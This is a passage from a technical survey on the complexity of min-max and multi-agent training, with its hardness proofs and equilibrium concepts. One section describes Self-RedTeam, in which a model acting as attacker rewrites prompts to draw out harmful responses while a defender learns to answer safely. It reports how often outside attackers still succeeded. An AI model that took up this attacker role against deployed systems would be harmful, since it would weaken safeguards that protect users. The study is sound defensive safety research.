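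In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose treating the set of states that play keeps returning to, cycles included, as the outcome of a game, instead of a Nash equilibrium. This makes sense for describing a market, but it is less useful to a developer who must release one model. If training cycles between helpfulness and safety, the model released depends on when training happened to stop.

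### Separate parameters in practice

Most training for helpfulness and safety doesn't have this structure. In weighted sums, MGDA and Safe RLHF, the objectives all act on the same network weights, and the only additional player is a multiplier whose problem is trivial. So the hardness of the imitation game doesn't apply to them.

Separate parameters are common elsewhere in machine learning. Balduzzi and colleagues list generative adversarial networks, hierarchical reinforcement learning (where one network sets goals for another) and curiosity (where one network learns to predict an agent's observations and the agent earns rewards when the predictions are wrong). Deep Q-learning, a standard method for training game-playing agents, comes close to the imitation game. One network estimates the future reward of each action and learns to match targets computed from a second network, a regularly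 updated copy of the first. At a balance, the network's estimates match the targets computed from those same estimates. If the system stores a separate estimate for every situation and action, this fixed point is easy to find, because the map from estimates to targets shrinks every error by a constant factor. An imitation game used in practice can therefore be easy to solve when F is well behaved.

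The hardness results could apply to language models if developers trained a drafter and an editor on different scores, or gave helpfulness and safety separate weights inside one model. An editor penalised for changing the draft would have a loss similar to the imitator's. For the problem to be hard, the drafter's best response would also have to depend on the editor in a sufficiently complicated way, and it is not known whether realistic helpfulness scores allow this.

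A developer who controls both networks can also avoid the question by training both on the same weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. The two networks then share a potential, and descent finds a stationary point at moderate precision. However, the developer must decide how much safety is worth relative to helpfulness, which wasn't necessary when the two were scored separately.

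## An attacker and a defender trained against each other

A drafter scored on helpfulness and an editor scored on safety can sometimes both gain from the same change. Developers also train pairs of models whose scores are exact opposites, so any change that raises one score lowers the other. One model writes prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, and the other learns to answer them safely. One of the models lowers a function f(x, y) by changing x, and the other raises the same function by changing y.

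Machine learning had contests of this kind before language models, including generative adversarial networks and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an image classifier learns from pictures that an opponent has altered, within a small, fixed limit, to raise the classifier's error. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) describes practical experience with such contests as frustrating. Training often oscillates or diverges, and the settings it passes through can be poor. Gradient methods rarely cause this much trouble when minimising a single function.

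### The safety claim

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a starting prompt, which may be harmful or harmless, the defender responds to the rewritten prompt, and a separate judge model scores the response. In the theory behind the method, an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender's objective is to raise the average score, and the attacker's is to lower it.

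Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average score down to −1, so at equilibrium the average must already be −1. But the defender could then raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two could not have been at equilibrium.

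The proof assumes the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. Language models usually sample their responses, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt on which no response scores above 0, and the defender refuses it, scoring 0. On a second prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender gives a useful, safe response (score 1) half the time and a harmful one (score −1) the other half. The second prompt's average score is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it, and the defender gains nothing by improving its responses to a prompt it never receives. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would respond harmfully to the second prompt half the time.

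*MAGIC* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, a stricter condition in which the defender must give the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Since a refusal scores 0, the best response to any prompt is safe. Under either condition, "safe" means only that the judge model scores the response as safe.

If training could choose the response to each prompt separately, this balance would be easy to describe. The defender would give the highest-scoring response to every prompt, and the attacker would send a prompt whose best response scores lowest. The difficulty is that training adjusts a network's weights, which affect the responses to many prompts at once. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

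### How much safer the models became

Liu and colleagues applied Self-RedTeam to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On a test set of disguised harmful requests, the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, gave harmful responses 74.2% of the time before self-play and 37.2% after. A version trained only as a defender, against a fixed set of prompts, did so 50.5% of the time. The self-play model still answered 96.9% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 99.2%.

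The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved more on safety but lost some helpfulness. Its rate of harmful responses on the same test fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, while its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

These results are good evidence that training against a changing opponent can work better than training against a fixed one, but they are not evidence that training reached an equilibrium. At the equilibrium in the theorem, no attacker could succeed, at least according to the judge model. During training, the defender responded safely to its own attacker almost every time, but three automated attackers from other research groups still succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model in 66%, 10.8% and 10.5% of tests (down from 76%, 21.8% and 17.0%).

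The training also differed from the game in the theorem. The game's score doesn't measure the quality of ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues trained the model on ordinary exchanges at the same time. Without this training, harmful responses on the main test fell further, to 27.2%, but the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o was only 21.0%, compared with 38.1% for the full method. Much of the balance between safety and helpfulness therefore came from a loss that was not part of the game.

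### A stationary point of a contest

The safety proof lets the attacker switch to any prompt and the defender switch to refusing everything. Gradient training makes only small changes to the weights, so the realistic target is a point where neither player can gain to first order. If each player's parameters lie between 0 and 1, a pair (x, y) is an *ε-approximate stationary point* of the min-max problem when

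$$-\nabla_x f(x,y)\cdot(x'-x) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_y f(x,y)\cdot(y'-y) \le \varepsilon$$

for all permitted x′ and y′. Away from the limits, this means that both gradients are nearly zero. At a limit, a gradient may still be large if it pushes the player against the limit. Up to a change in the tolerance, these points are the approximate fixed points of gradient descent-ascent.

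Stationarity is a weak condition. For example, if f(x, y) = (x − y)², with both numbers between 0 and 1, both slopes are zero at x = y = 0.5, so the point is stationary. But f is at its lowest there, and the player trying to raise it could gain 0.25 by jumping to 0 or 1. If jumps are allowed, this contest has no equilibrium, because one player gains by closing any gap between the numbers and the other then gains by reopening it. Stationary points always exist, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a contest has even a rough equilibrium with jumps allowed is NP-hard.

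A proof that stationary points are hard to find also applies to stricter targets. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that the usual kinds of local solution to a min-max problem are all stationary points, so a fast method for finding any of these kinds whenever one is guaranteed to exist would also find stationary points.

### Joint constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding these points is PPAD-complete if the players' constraints are joint. For example, x and y may each be anywhere between 0 and 1 but must stay within 0.1 of each other. They also proved that any method that only queries the function and its gradient needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

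Bernasconi and Castiglioni explain why joint constraints made the proof possible. The earlier constructions all use a function of the form

$$f(x,y) = F(x)\cdot(x-y),$$

where F assigns a direction to every point. The slope for y is −F(x). The slope for x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y, which is small if the constraints keep the players close together. The first player steps against its slope and the second steps along its own, so both move in the direction −F(x). The pair therefore travels almost like a single point that follows whatever directions F gives. Finding a place where such a point can stop is PPAD-hard, even if F is linear.

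With ordinary minimisation, this trick fails because a function's own slopes can't move a point in arbitrary directions. Daskalakis and colleagues also give another intuition. Suppose every move changes f by 1. In a minimisation, f is 100 lower after 100 moves, so its value at any point on the path depends on how far along the path that point is. A short program for computing f would therefore have to work out each point's position on an exponentially long path, which could be as hard as following the path. In a contest, one player's move lowers f by 1 and the other's raises it by 1. The same few values can repeat along the whole path, so the program needs only local information. The path can even close into a loop, which is impossible when every move lowers f.

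The 2020 theorem doesn't cover separate attacker and defender networks, because they have product constraints, meaning the limits on one network's weights don't depend on the other's. Self-RedTeam instead uses one set of weights θ for both roles, as if the constraint were x = y. If both roles count equally, each update adds the attacker's step to the defender's. For the function above, the sum is −2F(θ), so training can stop only where a point following F would stop. Training one network in both roles is therefore PPAD-hard in general. This is an inference from the earlier construction, and Self-RedTeam's actual objective may be far easier.

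### Why imitation fails under product constraints

Without joint constraints, a proof must control the gap between the players in some other way. The imitation game can't be used for this, because in a contest the player being imitated tries to move away from the imitator.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni solve this by no longer requiring x and y to be close and using the gap between them to carry information. A large gap stands for 1 and a small gap for 0. With enough such gaps, a contest can represent a circuit.

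The circuit comes from a problem called *Pure-Circuit*, which Argyrios Deligkas and colleagues had proved PPAD-complete in 2022. Each node of the circuit takes the value 0, 1 or "undetermined", and each is the output of exactly one gate. There are two kinds of gate:

- A NOR gate has two inputs. Its output must be 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if at least one input is 1. Otherwise the output may be anything.
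- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it. If the input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

The task is to find values that satisfy every gate. The circuit may contain loops, so computing the values one after another isn't enough. In the smallest interesting example, a PURIFY gate turns node u into nodes v and w, and a NOR gate turns v and w back into u. If u is 0, then v and w are 0, and the NOR gate requires u to be 1. If u is 1, the NOR gate requires it to be 0. So u must be undetermined, and the solution is to set one of v and w to 0 and leave the other undetermined.

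For each node q, one player controls a block of variables x^q and the other controls a block y^q. The node's value is 0 if the squared distance between the blocks is at most 3m, 1 if it is at least 3m + 1, and undetermined in between, where m is the number of variables in a second problem introduced below. Smooth threshold functions then use the squared distances at a gate's input nodes to compute the target signal s_q for its output node. For a PURIFY gate, the two thresholds are shifted in opposite directions, so an input halfway between 0 and 1 gives one output of 1 and one of 0.

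### Guessing the unwanted slope

The function f must give the players an incentive to make each gap match its signal. It is the sum of s_q H_q over the nodes, plus correction terms. H_q depends only on the variables at node q and should push the players apart when the signal is 1. When the signal is 0, H_q has no effect and the correction terms should close the gap.

But node q is also an input to other gates, so changing its gap changes the signals further along the circuit, which changes f. The players therefore have an incentive to set q's gap for its effect on later nodes, whatever the gate before it requires. Bernasconi and Castiglioni write Δ_q for the size of this unwanted effect. The effect adds 2Δ_q(x − y) to the slope for x and subtracts the same amount from the slope for y. Nobody knows the value of Δ_q in advance, because it depends on the solution.

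Their remedy is to make n copies of the variables at every node and guess a different value for each copy. Copy i gets a correction term

$$M_i\,\|x_i^q - y_i^q\|^2,$$

with the numbers M_i evenly spaced from a large negative value to a large positive one. The effective coefficient on the squared gap in copy i is then M_i + Δ_q. If Δ_q is 1.8 and the guesses are the whole numbers from −3 to 3, the guess of −2 leaves only −0.2.

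In copies with a bad guess, the coefficient is large in magnitude and the gap nearly closes. If the coefficient is positive, the player lowering f moves towards its opponent, and the opponent moves away in the same direction. If it is negative, they swap roles. The variables have a limited range, so this movement can stop only when the gap is small. At a stationary point, the gap is at most roughly proportional to 1/|M_i + Δ_q|.

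This also solves a problem with the number of guesses. Adding copies widens their range, but it also adds terms to f and could make Δ_q larger. The total gap over all the copies behaves like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows very slowly, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand terms and about 14.4 after a million. Bernasconi and Castiglioni choose H_q so that its size is limited by the total gap at its node, so Δ_q grows just as slowly. The range of the guesses grows in proportion to n, so with enough copies some guesses must be close to −Δ_q.

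### How a failure solves another hard problem

In the copies with good guesses, H_q should force the players apart whenever the signal is 1. But H_q must be zero when x = y, because the gap has to limit its size. Brouwer's theorem implies that any such function has a stationary point with x = y, so the construction can't rule out a failure in which the signal is 1 and the gap remains zero.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make that failure hard to find. They set

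$$H_q = \sum_i (Dx_i^q + c)\cdot(x_i^q - y_i^q),$$

which is the function from the joint-constraint proofs with a linear F. The matrix D and vector c come from a problem called *LinVI*, short for linear variational inequality. It asks for a point z, with all m coordinates between 0 and 1, such that

$$(Dz+c)\cdot(z'-z) \ge -\rho$$

for every other permitted point z′. Without the limits, it would be enough to solve the linear equations Dz = −c. With them, each coordinate may be at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives 3^m combinations to consider. The problem is PPAD-hard even if the tolerance ρ is a fixed constant.

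Suppose now that a fast method returns a stationary point of the contest. The rest of the argument checks the nodes one by one:

1. If the signal at a node is 0, the gap closes in every copy except at most two, whose guesses almost exactly cancel Δ_q. Each of these contributes at most m to the squared distance, and the others contribute very little. The total is below 3m, so the node correctly counts as 0.
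2. If the signal is 1 and a well-guessed copy has a tiny gap, the slopes in that copy are almost exactly Dx + c and its negative. Since neither player can gain, x solves LinVI.
3. If the signal is 1 and no copy solves LinVI, every well-guessed copy has a noticeable gap. There are enough of these copies to take the total above 3m + 1, so the node correctly counts as 1.

So either some copy solves LinVI or the gaps solve Pure-Circuit. Bernasconi and Castiglioni build both problems from the same End-of-the-Line instance, and a solution to either gives a solution to that instance, so a fast method for finding stationary points would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Daskalakis and colleagues had already proved that finding stationary points is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete.

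The result applies when 1/ε grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. The proof is not designed to keep the numbers small. It uses at least 2⁶⁴ copies per node, and its tolerance is at most 2⁻¹⁴⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴³, even for a tiny circuit. These constants don't matter for a statement about how running time grows, but the theorem doesn't show that a contest with a few billion parameters is hard to solve at a tolerance of 0.01.

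### Exponentially many queries

The February proof assumes that some problems in PPAD have no fast methods. It also left open whether a method could need only a few queries if it did enough computation between them, because Pure-Circuit has no hidden part and a method with unlimited computing time could solve it without any queries.

In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues closed this gap. They added a third kind of gate, which computes a hidden function of its inputs that a method can learn about only through queries. They also replaced LinVI with the problem of finding a fixed point of a hidden map, because a method can learn everything about a linear problem from a modest number of queries. Their proof uses a 1989 theorem by Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis that finding Brouwer fixed points can take exponentially many queries.

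Every method needs a number of queries exponential in some fixed power of the number of parameters d, even when ε shrinks only polynomially in d. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. It holds for methods with unlimited computing time, and for methods that can also query second derivatives or derivatives of any other fixed order. So replacing gradient steps with a method that uses curvature, such as Newton's method, doesn't avoid this bound.

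At the same precision, plain minimisation needs only on the order of 1/ε² queries, or about 10,000 at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

At realistic sizes, the proof gives a weaker bound than the word "exponential" may again suggest. Solving the circuit problem takes a number of queries exponential in the cube root of the number of nodes, and the number of parameters in the contest, d, is on the order of the twelfth power of the number of nodes. The combined bound is therefore exponential in roughly the 36th root of d, which is about 2.2 for a trillion parameters. A better construction might give a much stronger bound, but this one has almost no implications for any particular network that exists today.

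### Quadratic functions and two variables

The functions in these proofs contain whole circuits, so perhaps only very complicated contests were hard. Two papers ruled this out in June 2026. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic functions in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) independently proves that the quadratic problem is PPAD-complete, as a by-product of a theorem about competing teams.

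One such function is x₁x₂ + x₁y₁ − y₁y₂. It is a straight line in each variable when the others are fixed, so choosing the best value for a single variable is trivial. The game xy from the beginning also has this form, but it is easy. The hard functions also contain products of two variables that belong to the same player, such as x₁x₂, which make the function neither convex for one player nor concave for the other.

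To get there, Bernasconi and colleagues first replace the smooth thresholds with short polynomials. For a NOR gate with inputs u and v and output q, the player lowering f gets three extra variables a, b and s, each between 0 and 1, and f gets the terms

$$a\,(3m - G_u) + b\,(3m - G_v) + \delta\, s\,(a + b - \tfrac12) + \delta^2 s\,H_q.$$

Here G_u and G_v are the squared gaps at the inputs, and δ is a small positive number. Because δ is small, the largest terms determine a and b. If G_u is clearly above 3m, the coefficient of a is negative, so the player sets a to 1. If G_u is clearly below 3m, the player sets a to 0. G_v determines b in the same way. The term with δ then determines s. If a and b are both 0, the coefficient of s is −δ/2, so the player sets s to 1. If either is 1, the coefficient is positive, so the player sets s to 0. This makes s the NOR of a and b, and it can serve as the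 signal that switches H_q on or off.

These terms are cubic because G_u and H_q are already quadratic. Both groups remove the cubic terms by rewriting them as combinations of cubes and approximating each cube with simpler pieces. Anagnostides and colleagues use many tangent lines to the cubic curve, with extra variables that select the right line at any stationary point. A final step replaces each square, such as x², with the product of x and a copy of x, and uses an extra variable of the opposing player to keep x and its copy equal.

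The last result in the series, an October 2026 theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues, instead reduces the number of variables to one per player. The problem is still CLS-hard, and deterministic methods need on the order of 1/√ε queries. If one player had two variables, hardness would follow from known results on minimisation, since f could depend only on that player's variables. With one variable each, they had to build new path pieces in which one coordinate goes downhill and the other uphill. They also had to check the edges of the square, where a point can be stationary for a contest but not for a minimisation.

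This result is about very high precision. At moderate precision the problem is easy, because with only two variables, checking every point on a fine enough grid takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to find an approximate stationary point. The problem's exact difficulty at high precision is still unknown and could be anywhere between CLS and PPAD.

### What remains possible

Together, these theorems show that no method can find a stationary point of every smooth contest in time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of parameters, unless PPAD = P. For methods that rely on queries, this holds unconditionally. A new optimiser can avoid this limit only by using some special property of the contest.

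These results don't rule out an efficient method for a fixed tolerance ε. Bernasconi and colleagues note that for each fixed ε there might be a method that needs about d^(1/ε) queries, which is polynomial in d. It would be of little practical use, because with ε = 0.1 and a million parameters it could need 10⁶⁰ queries.

Particular training problems may also be much easier than the worst case. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives a method that takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach a stationary point, provided the second player's problem meets a regularity condition. It isn't known whether contests between language models meet that condition, or whether they can contain anything like the circuits in the hardness proofs.

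Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that their theorem gives a more fundamental reason why generative adversarial networks and similar systems are hard to train. The theorem may explain why nobody has found a method that always works, but it doesn't explain any particular failure. Gradient descent-ascent fails even on the easy game xy, so when an attacker and a defender keep cycling, a poor update rule is at least as plausible a cause as computational hardness, and it is much easier to test.

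## Many AI systems learning together

Some training setups involve more than one attacker and one defender. A chatbot and its safety filter might train separately against two attack models, and agents from different companies might keep learning while they trade. Each system could treat the others as part of its environment and train as if it were alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct only while the others are not learning.

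### Two against two

In a *team zero-sum game*, each combination of the players' actions has a single payoff. Every member of one team receives that payoff, and every member of the other team receives its negative. Each player chooses a probability for each of its actions, and teammates randomise independently.

In June 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each side. The result holds even at moderate precision, when 1/ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Combined with earlier results, it gives a complete picture:

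| Teams | Finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time, even exactly |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete at exponentially small ε |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete even when 1/ε is polynomial |

The middle case is easy at moderate precision. The lone player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the game is nonconvex-concave, as it is for a safety constraint with a bounded multiplier.

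A team with a common aim doesn't behave like one player, so games between two full teams aren't necessarily easy just because games between two players are. There was some reason to hope they would be, since zero-sum games are easy with two players and hard with three, and a 2011 proof of hardness for teams needed three of them, as Bernasconi and colleagues explain. To see how a team differs from a player, suppose two teammates earn 1 if they pick the same one of two options and 0 otherwise. If they pick the first option with probabilities p and q, their expected payoff is pq + (1−p)(1−q). When p and q rise together from 0 to 1, the payoff falls from 1 to ½ and then climbs back to 1. The payoff is therefore not concave in the team's probabilities, even though it is linear in each player's.

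The proof builds on the hardness of quadratic contests. A term such as x₁x₂ needs two independent players on one team, each supplying one factor. A cubic term would need a third teammate, which is why Anagnostides and colleagues had to remove cubic terms first. Each player represents all its team's variables by dividing its probability into blocks, one per variable. Extra payoffs keep the blocks equally likely and make teammates' blocks match.

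The hardness depends on teammates having to randomise separately. If they could draw their actions from a shared random source, each team would act as one player choosing a joint action, and linear programming would solve the game.

It is still open whether team games are hard at a fixed tolerance, but more is known about games in which every player has its own payoffs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, polynomial-time methods reach a tolerance of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. The tolerance they guarantee rises toward 1 as players are added, and at 1 any behaviour counts as an equilibrium. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that this weakening is probably unavoidable: for every fixed tolerance below 1, there is a number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time method works, even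 if a fixed share of the players may still have gains available above that tolerance.

Their result assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time. Recent preprints from OpenAI and from Anthropic's Claude report refutations of a similar hypothesis about satisfiability, but Deng and colleagues note that the reported speedups are too small to contradict PPAD-ETH directly. The number of players needed depends on ε, so the theorem doesn't show that a game among five or ten agents is hard at any particular tolerance.

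### Letting the players share a signal

A shared random source can help players with conflicting aims too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the three equilibria, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In the third, both randomise. If the other driver swerves with probability p, a driver earns 7p by going straight and 6p + 2(1−p) by swerving. These are equal at p = 2/3, where each driver's expected payoff is about 4.67.

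Suppose instead that a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability one third, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and earns 7 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying earns 4 on average and disobeying earns 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects to earn 5, more than in the randomised equilibrium.

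Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974. A *correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution μ over actions such that no player gains by departing from the action recommended to it. Up to a tolerance ε, this means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i),\,a_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(a)\big] + \varepsilon$$

for every player i and every rule φ that replaces recommended actions with others. Here u_i is the player's payoff, a_i is its own action and a_{−i} stands for everyone else's. A *coarse* correlated equilibrium has to satisfy this only when φ always gives the same action. In other words, a player must decide whether to ignore the mediator before hearing the recommendation.

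Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. With two actions per player, as in Chicken, the correlated and coarse conditions are equivalent. Both conditions are linear in the probabilities μ assigns, so linear programming finds an equilibrium of either kind in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

### How learners reach a coarse equilibrium

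Players can also reach a coarse equilibrium without a mediator or knowledge of one another's payoffs. A player's *regret* after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by always playing its best single action, with the others' play unchanged. The multiplicative-weights rule, a form of the mirror descent used in preference games, keeps regret low. The player starts with a weight of 1 on each of its n actions and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies every action's weight by e^{ηu}, where u, between 0 and 1, is what that action would have earned.

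To bound the regret, we estimate the final sum of the weights in two ways. Let G be the player's total expected payoff and G* the total for the best single action. That action alone has a final weight of e^{ηG*}, so the sum is at least this large. But if the player expects a payoff of g in some round, that round multiplies the sum by at most e^{ηg + η²/8}, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. The sum starts at n, so it ends at no more than n·e^{ηG + η²T/8}. Comparing the two estimates gives

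$$G^* - G \;\le\; \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With η = √(8 ln n / T), the right-hand side is √(T ln n / 2). The average regret per round is therefore at most ε after ln(n)/(2ε²) rounds.

Suppose every player follows such a rule. Pick one of the T rounds at random and let all players draw actions with the probabilities they used in that round. The most a player could gain by switching to one fixed action is exactly its average regret, so this joint distribution is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. With 1,000 actions each and ε = 0.05, about 1,400 rounds are enough. With a million actions each, the number of rounds only doubles, and it doesn't depend on the number of players.

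To use the rule, a player must know what every action would have earned. If it sees only the payoff of the action it took, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to n instead of ln(n). A language model has too many possible responses for this to be practical unless the responses share some structure.

### Games played over time

In a *stochastic game*, the players' actions affect both their immediate rewards and the state they face next. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A *stationary* policy uses the same action probabilities whenever a state recurs. A network with frozen weights has a stationary policy if its only input is the current state.

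For stationary policies, even a coarse equilibrium is hard to find. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves PPAD-hardness with two players, a discount factor of ½ and a fixed tolerance. Only one player acts in each state of its games, so a shared signal has nothing to coordinate, and every coarse equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium. Each state represents a node in a circuit, the probability of one of its two actions represents the node's value, and the rewards make these values follow the circuit's gates. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford also proved hardness with games of this kind.

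*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty does not come only from that lack of coordination. In the games it studies, both players act in every state and both affect the rewards, but one player alone controls which state comes next. A shared signal can make a real difference in these games, yet the problem remains PPAD-complete at a fixed tolerance.

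Both results require that no player can gain from any starting state. If the condition needs to hold only on average over starting states, the proofs at a fixed tolerance rely on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture that certain circuit problems stay PPAD-hard even if a small share of the gates may fail. Deng and colleagues note that a 2026 preprint from OpenAI reports a proof of this conjecture.

The problem becomes easy if policies may also depend on the time step. A computer can then work backwards: it finds a coarse equilibrium for each state at the last step, adds the resulting values to the rewards one step earlier, and repeats. Discounting makes the distant future negligible, so with γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, about 46 steps are enough. Language-model agents usually take the conversation so far as input, so their policies can depend on time, though the number of possible states is then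 enormous.

Working backwards requires knowing the game's rules. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang also give a method for players who must learn the rules by playing. It needs a polynomial number of trial games and a source of randomness that all players can see. But the bound on the number of trial games includes the tenth power of the number of steps, which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ for 46 steps.

Another way to make low-regret learning efficient in Farina and colleagues' games is to let the players randomly draw one set of stationary policies at the start and follow it throughout. The initial draw coordinates their behaviour across all states, which a single stationary rule can't do.

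### When payoffs are not concave

When players are neural networks, their payoffs aren't concave in their parameters, and keeping regret low against every fixed setting of the weights would require solving hard global optimisation problems. In 2024, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues studied solution concepts similar to correlated equilibria for these games. Kalavasis and colleagues note that these solution concepts avoid the hardness of finding stationary points in min-max problems.

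Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, give a general version of this approach. Let ξ(x) again be the update field, the list of the players' own slopes. At an approximate stationary point, ξ(x)·(x′−x) is at least −ε for every permitted x′. Zhang and colleagues ask only for a distribution μ that satisfies this on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\xi(x)\cdot(x'-x)\big] \ge -\varepsilon \quad \text{for every permitted } x'.$$

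Such distributions can provably always be found in polynomial time. According to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025), the time is polynomial in the number of parameters and log(1/ε), so even very high precision is computationally feasible.

At moderate precision, plain gradient steps do the job. Suppose the permitted region has diameter D and ξ is never longer than G. Each step x_{t+1} = x_t − ηξ(x_t), pulled back into the region if necessary, satisfies

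$$\|x_{t+1}-x'\|^2 \le \|x_t-x'\|^2 - 2\eta\,\xi(x_t)\cdot(x_t-x') + \eta^2G^2.$$

When we add this up over T steps, most of the distances cancel. If we set η = D/(G√T), the average of ξ(x_t)·(x_t−x′) is at most DG/√T, so after (DG/ε)² steps a random point from the run meets the condition. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the payoffs, so it applies to gradient descent-ascent on the contests whose stationary points are PPAD-hard to find.

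It works because the condition is weak. In the game xy, a path that circles the origin forever satisfies it. A single player minimizing −x²/2 over [−1, 1] also satisfies it by choosing −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The player could lower its loss at either point by moving away from zero, but the condition covers only moves towards one target shared by both points, and no such target improves the average over the two.

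### One average, many models

Low-regret learning guarantees something about the whole run, not about the final model. Averaging each player's behaviour separately doesn't solve this in general. Suppose the two drivers in Chicken take turns going straight while the other swerves. Each goes straight half the time and earns 4.5 on average. If each driver instead goes straight with probability ½ independently, they crash a quarter of the time and earn only 3.75 on average. Either could then earn 4 by always swerving, so the separate averages aren't even a coarse equilibrium. Separate averages do work in two-player zero-sum games, so they are enough for preference games between policies.

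In general, to keep the guarantee, developers would have to store the policies from every round and make all the systems use the same randomly chosen round. One developer could do this with a shared random seed, but competing companies might not have a random signal that they all trust.

Coarse equilibria can also include plainly bad choices. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same file format, A or B, and 0 otherwise. The first agent can also run a pointless check that lowers its payoff by 0.1. A shared coin toss picks the format, both agents follow it, and the first agent always runs the check, so it earns 0.9. If it ignored the coin and always chose A without the check, it would match the other agent only half the time and earn 0.5 on average. So the coin-toss arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the first agent would always do better by choosing the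 same format without the check. Multiplicative weights would learn to skip the check, because skipping it earns more in every round, but low regret alone doesn't guarantee this.

Collusion between pricing algorithms is a more serious case. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that low regret can permit this too. A full correlated equilibrium would rule out the pointless check and can limit this kind of collusion. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often say low-regret self-play reaches full correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse ones. Players with short lists of actions can reach full correlated equilibria by keeping their *swap regret* low. This stricter measure compares their play with every rule for replacing one action with another.

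When players have continuous choices, a full correlated equilibrium can be as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues proved this in October 2026 using the imitation game, in which player 1 chooses x to match F(y) and player 2 chooses y to match x. With squared losses, a player's best reply to an uncertain target is the target's average. So at a correlated equilibrium, each recommended y is an average of x values, each itself an average of F(y) values. The recommended y values therefore form a *fixed set*, a finite set in which every point is a weighted average of F's values on the set.

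Fixed sets look easier to find than fixed points. For example, if F(y) = 1 − y, then {0, 1} is a fixed set because F swaps its members, but the only fixed point is ½. The proof rules out sets like this by running several copies of F side by side, each slowed down by a different amount. The same pattern of averaging must work for every copy. A very slow copy hardly moves any point, so each point is almost an average of other points in the set, and connected points must therefore be close together. With enough copies, at least one of the points must be an approximate fixed point of F.

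The theorem applies when the tolerance ε is small relative to the number of combinations the equilibrium may list. If the list can have about 1/ε points, applying F repeatedly produces an approximate fixed set. For a fixed tolerance, recent swap-regret methods find correlated equilibria efficiently even in some games with very large choice sets.

Another remedy is to consider only linear changes to a recommendation, for which polynomial-time methods exist in general convex games. This still rules out the pointless check, because moving all of an agent's probability from one option to another is a linear change.

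## Getting many people to agree on many objectives

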